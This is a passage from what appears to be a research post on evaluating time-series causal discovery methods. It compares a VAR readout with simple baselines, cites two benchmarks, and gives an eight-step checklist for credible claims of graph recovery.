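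The VAR was the most reliable method overall, which is mildly encouraging for the weight product of a wide linear bottleneck. But it beat a rule based on average flow by only 0.05. That margin may also be inflated, because Stein and colleagues reported each method at the settings that scored best against the true graph. Someone studying a new river wouldn't have the true graph to choose settings with.

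Simple methods do not always perform best. In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested time-series methods under eight violated assumptions and found that deep learning methods did best overall in most of them. *TCD-Arena* covers 33 violations and ten methods, and reports that combining several methods can make results more robust. Methods rank differently across benchmarks, so doing well on only one is weak evidence for a readout.

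### Checklist for a claim of recovery

1. Before training, write down the true edges, the rule for combining lags and the main score.
2. Include Lasso and ridge regression, tuned by forecast error on held-out data, and at least two classical causal methods, such as PCMCI and the full Granger test. Give every method the same time points and lags, and compare forecasts as well as graphs.
3. Add baselines that should fail, such as regression in random order, sorting by variance, and any simple rule that the subject suggests. The readout's margin over these is the part that needs explaining.
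4. Standardise every series, and report the raw scores too.
5. Record the source of each true edge, and whether it is causal, definitional, a proxy or soft. Merge series that measure the same thing before training.
6. Recompute the ranking of methods without each doubtful edge, leaving that pair out of the scoring altogether. If the order changes, report the range of scores instead of a winner.
7. State the number of real edges and candidate pairs. Simulate new recordings, or resample blocks of a real one, instead of changing only the training seed.
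8. Use at least two unrelated families of equations, including one on which linear regression fails, and a real dataset with a documented graph.
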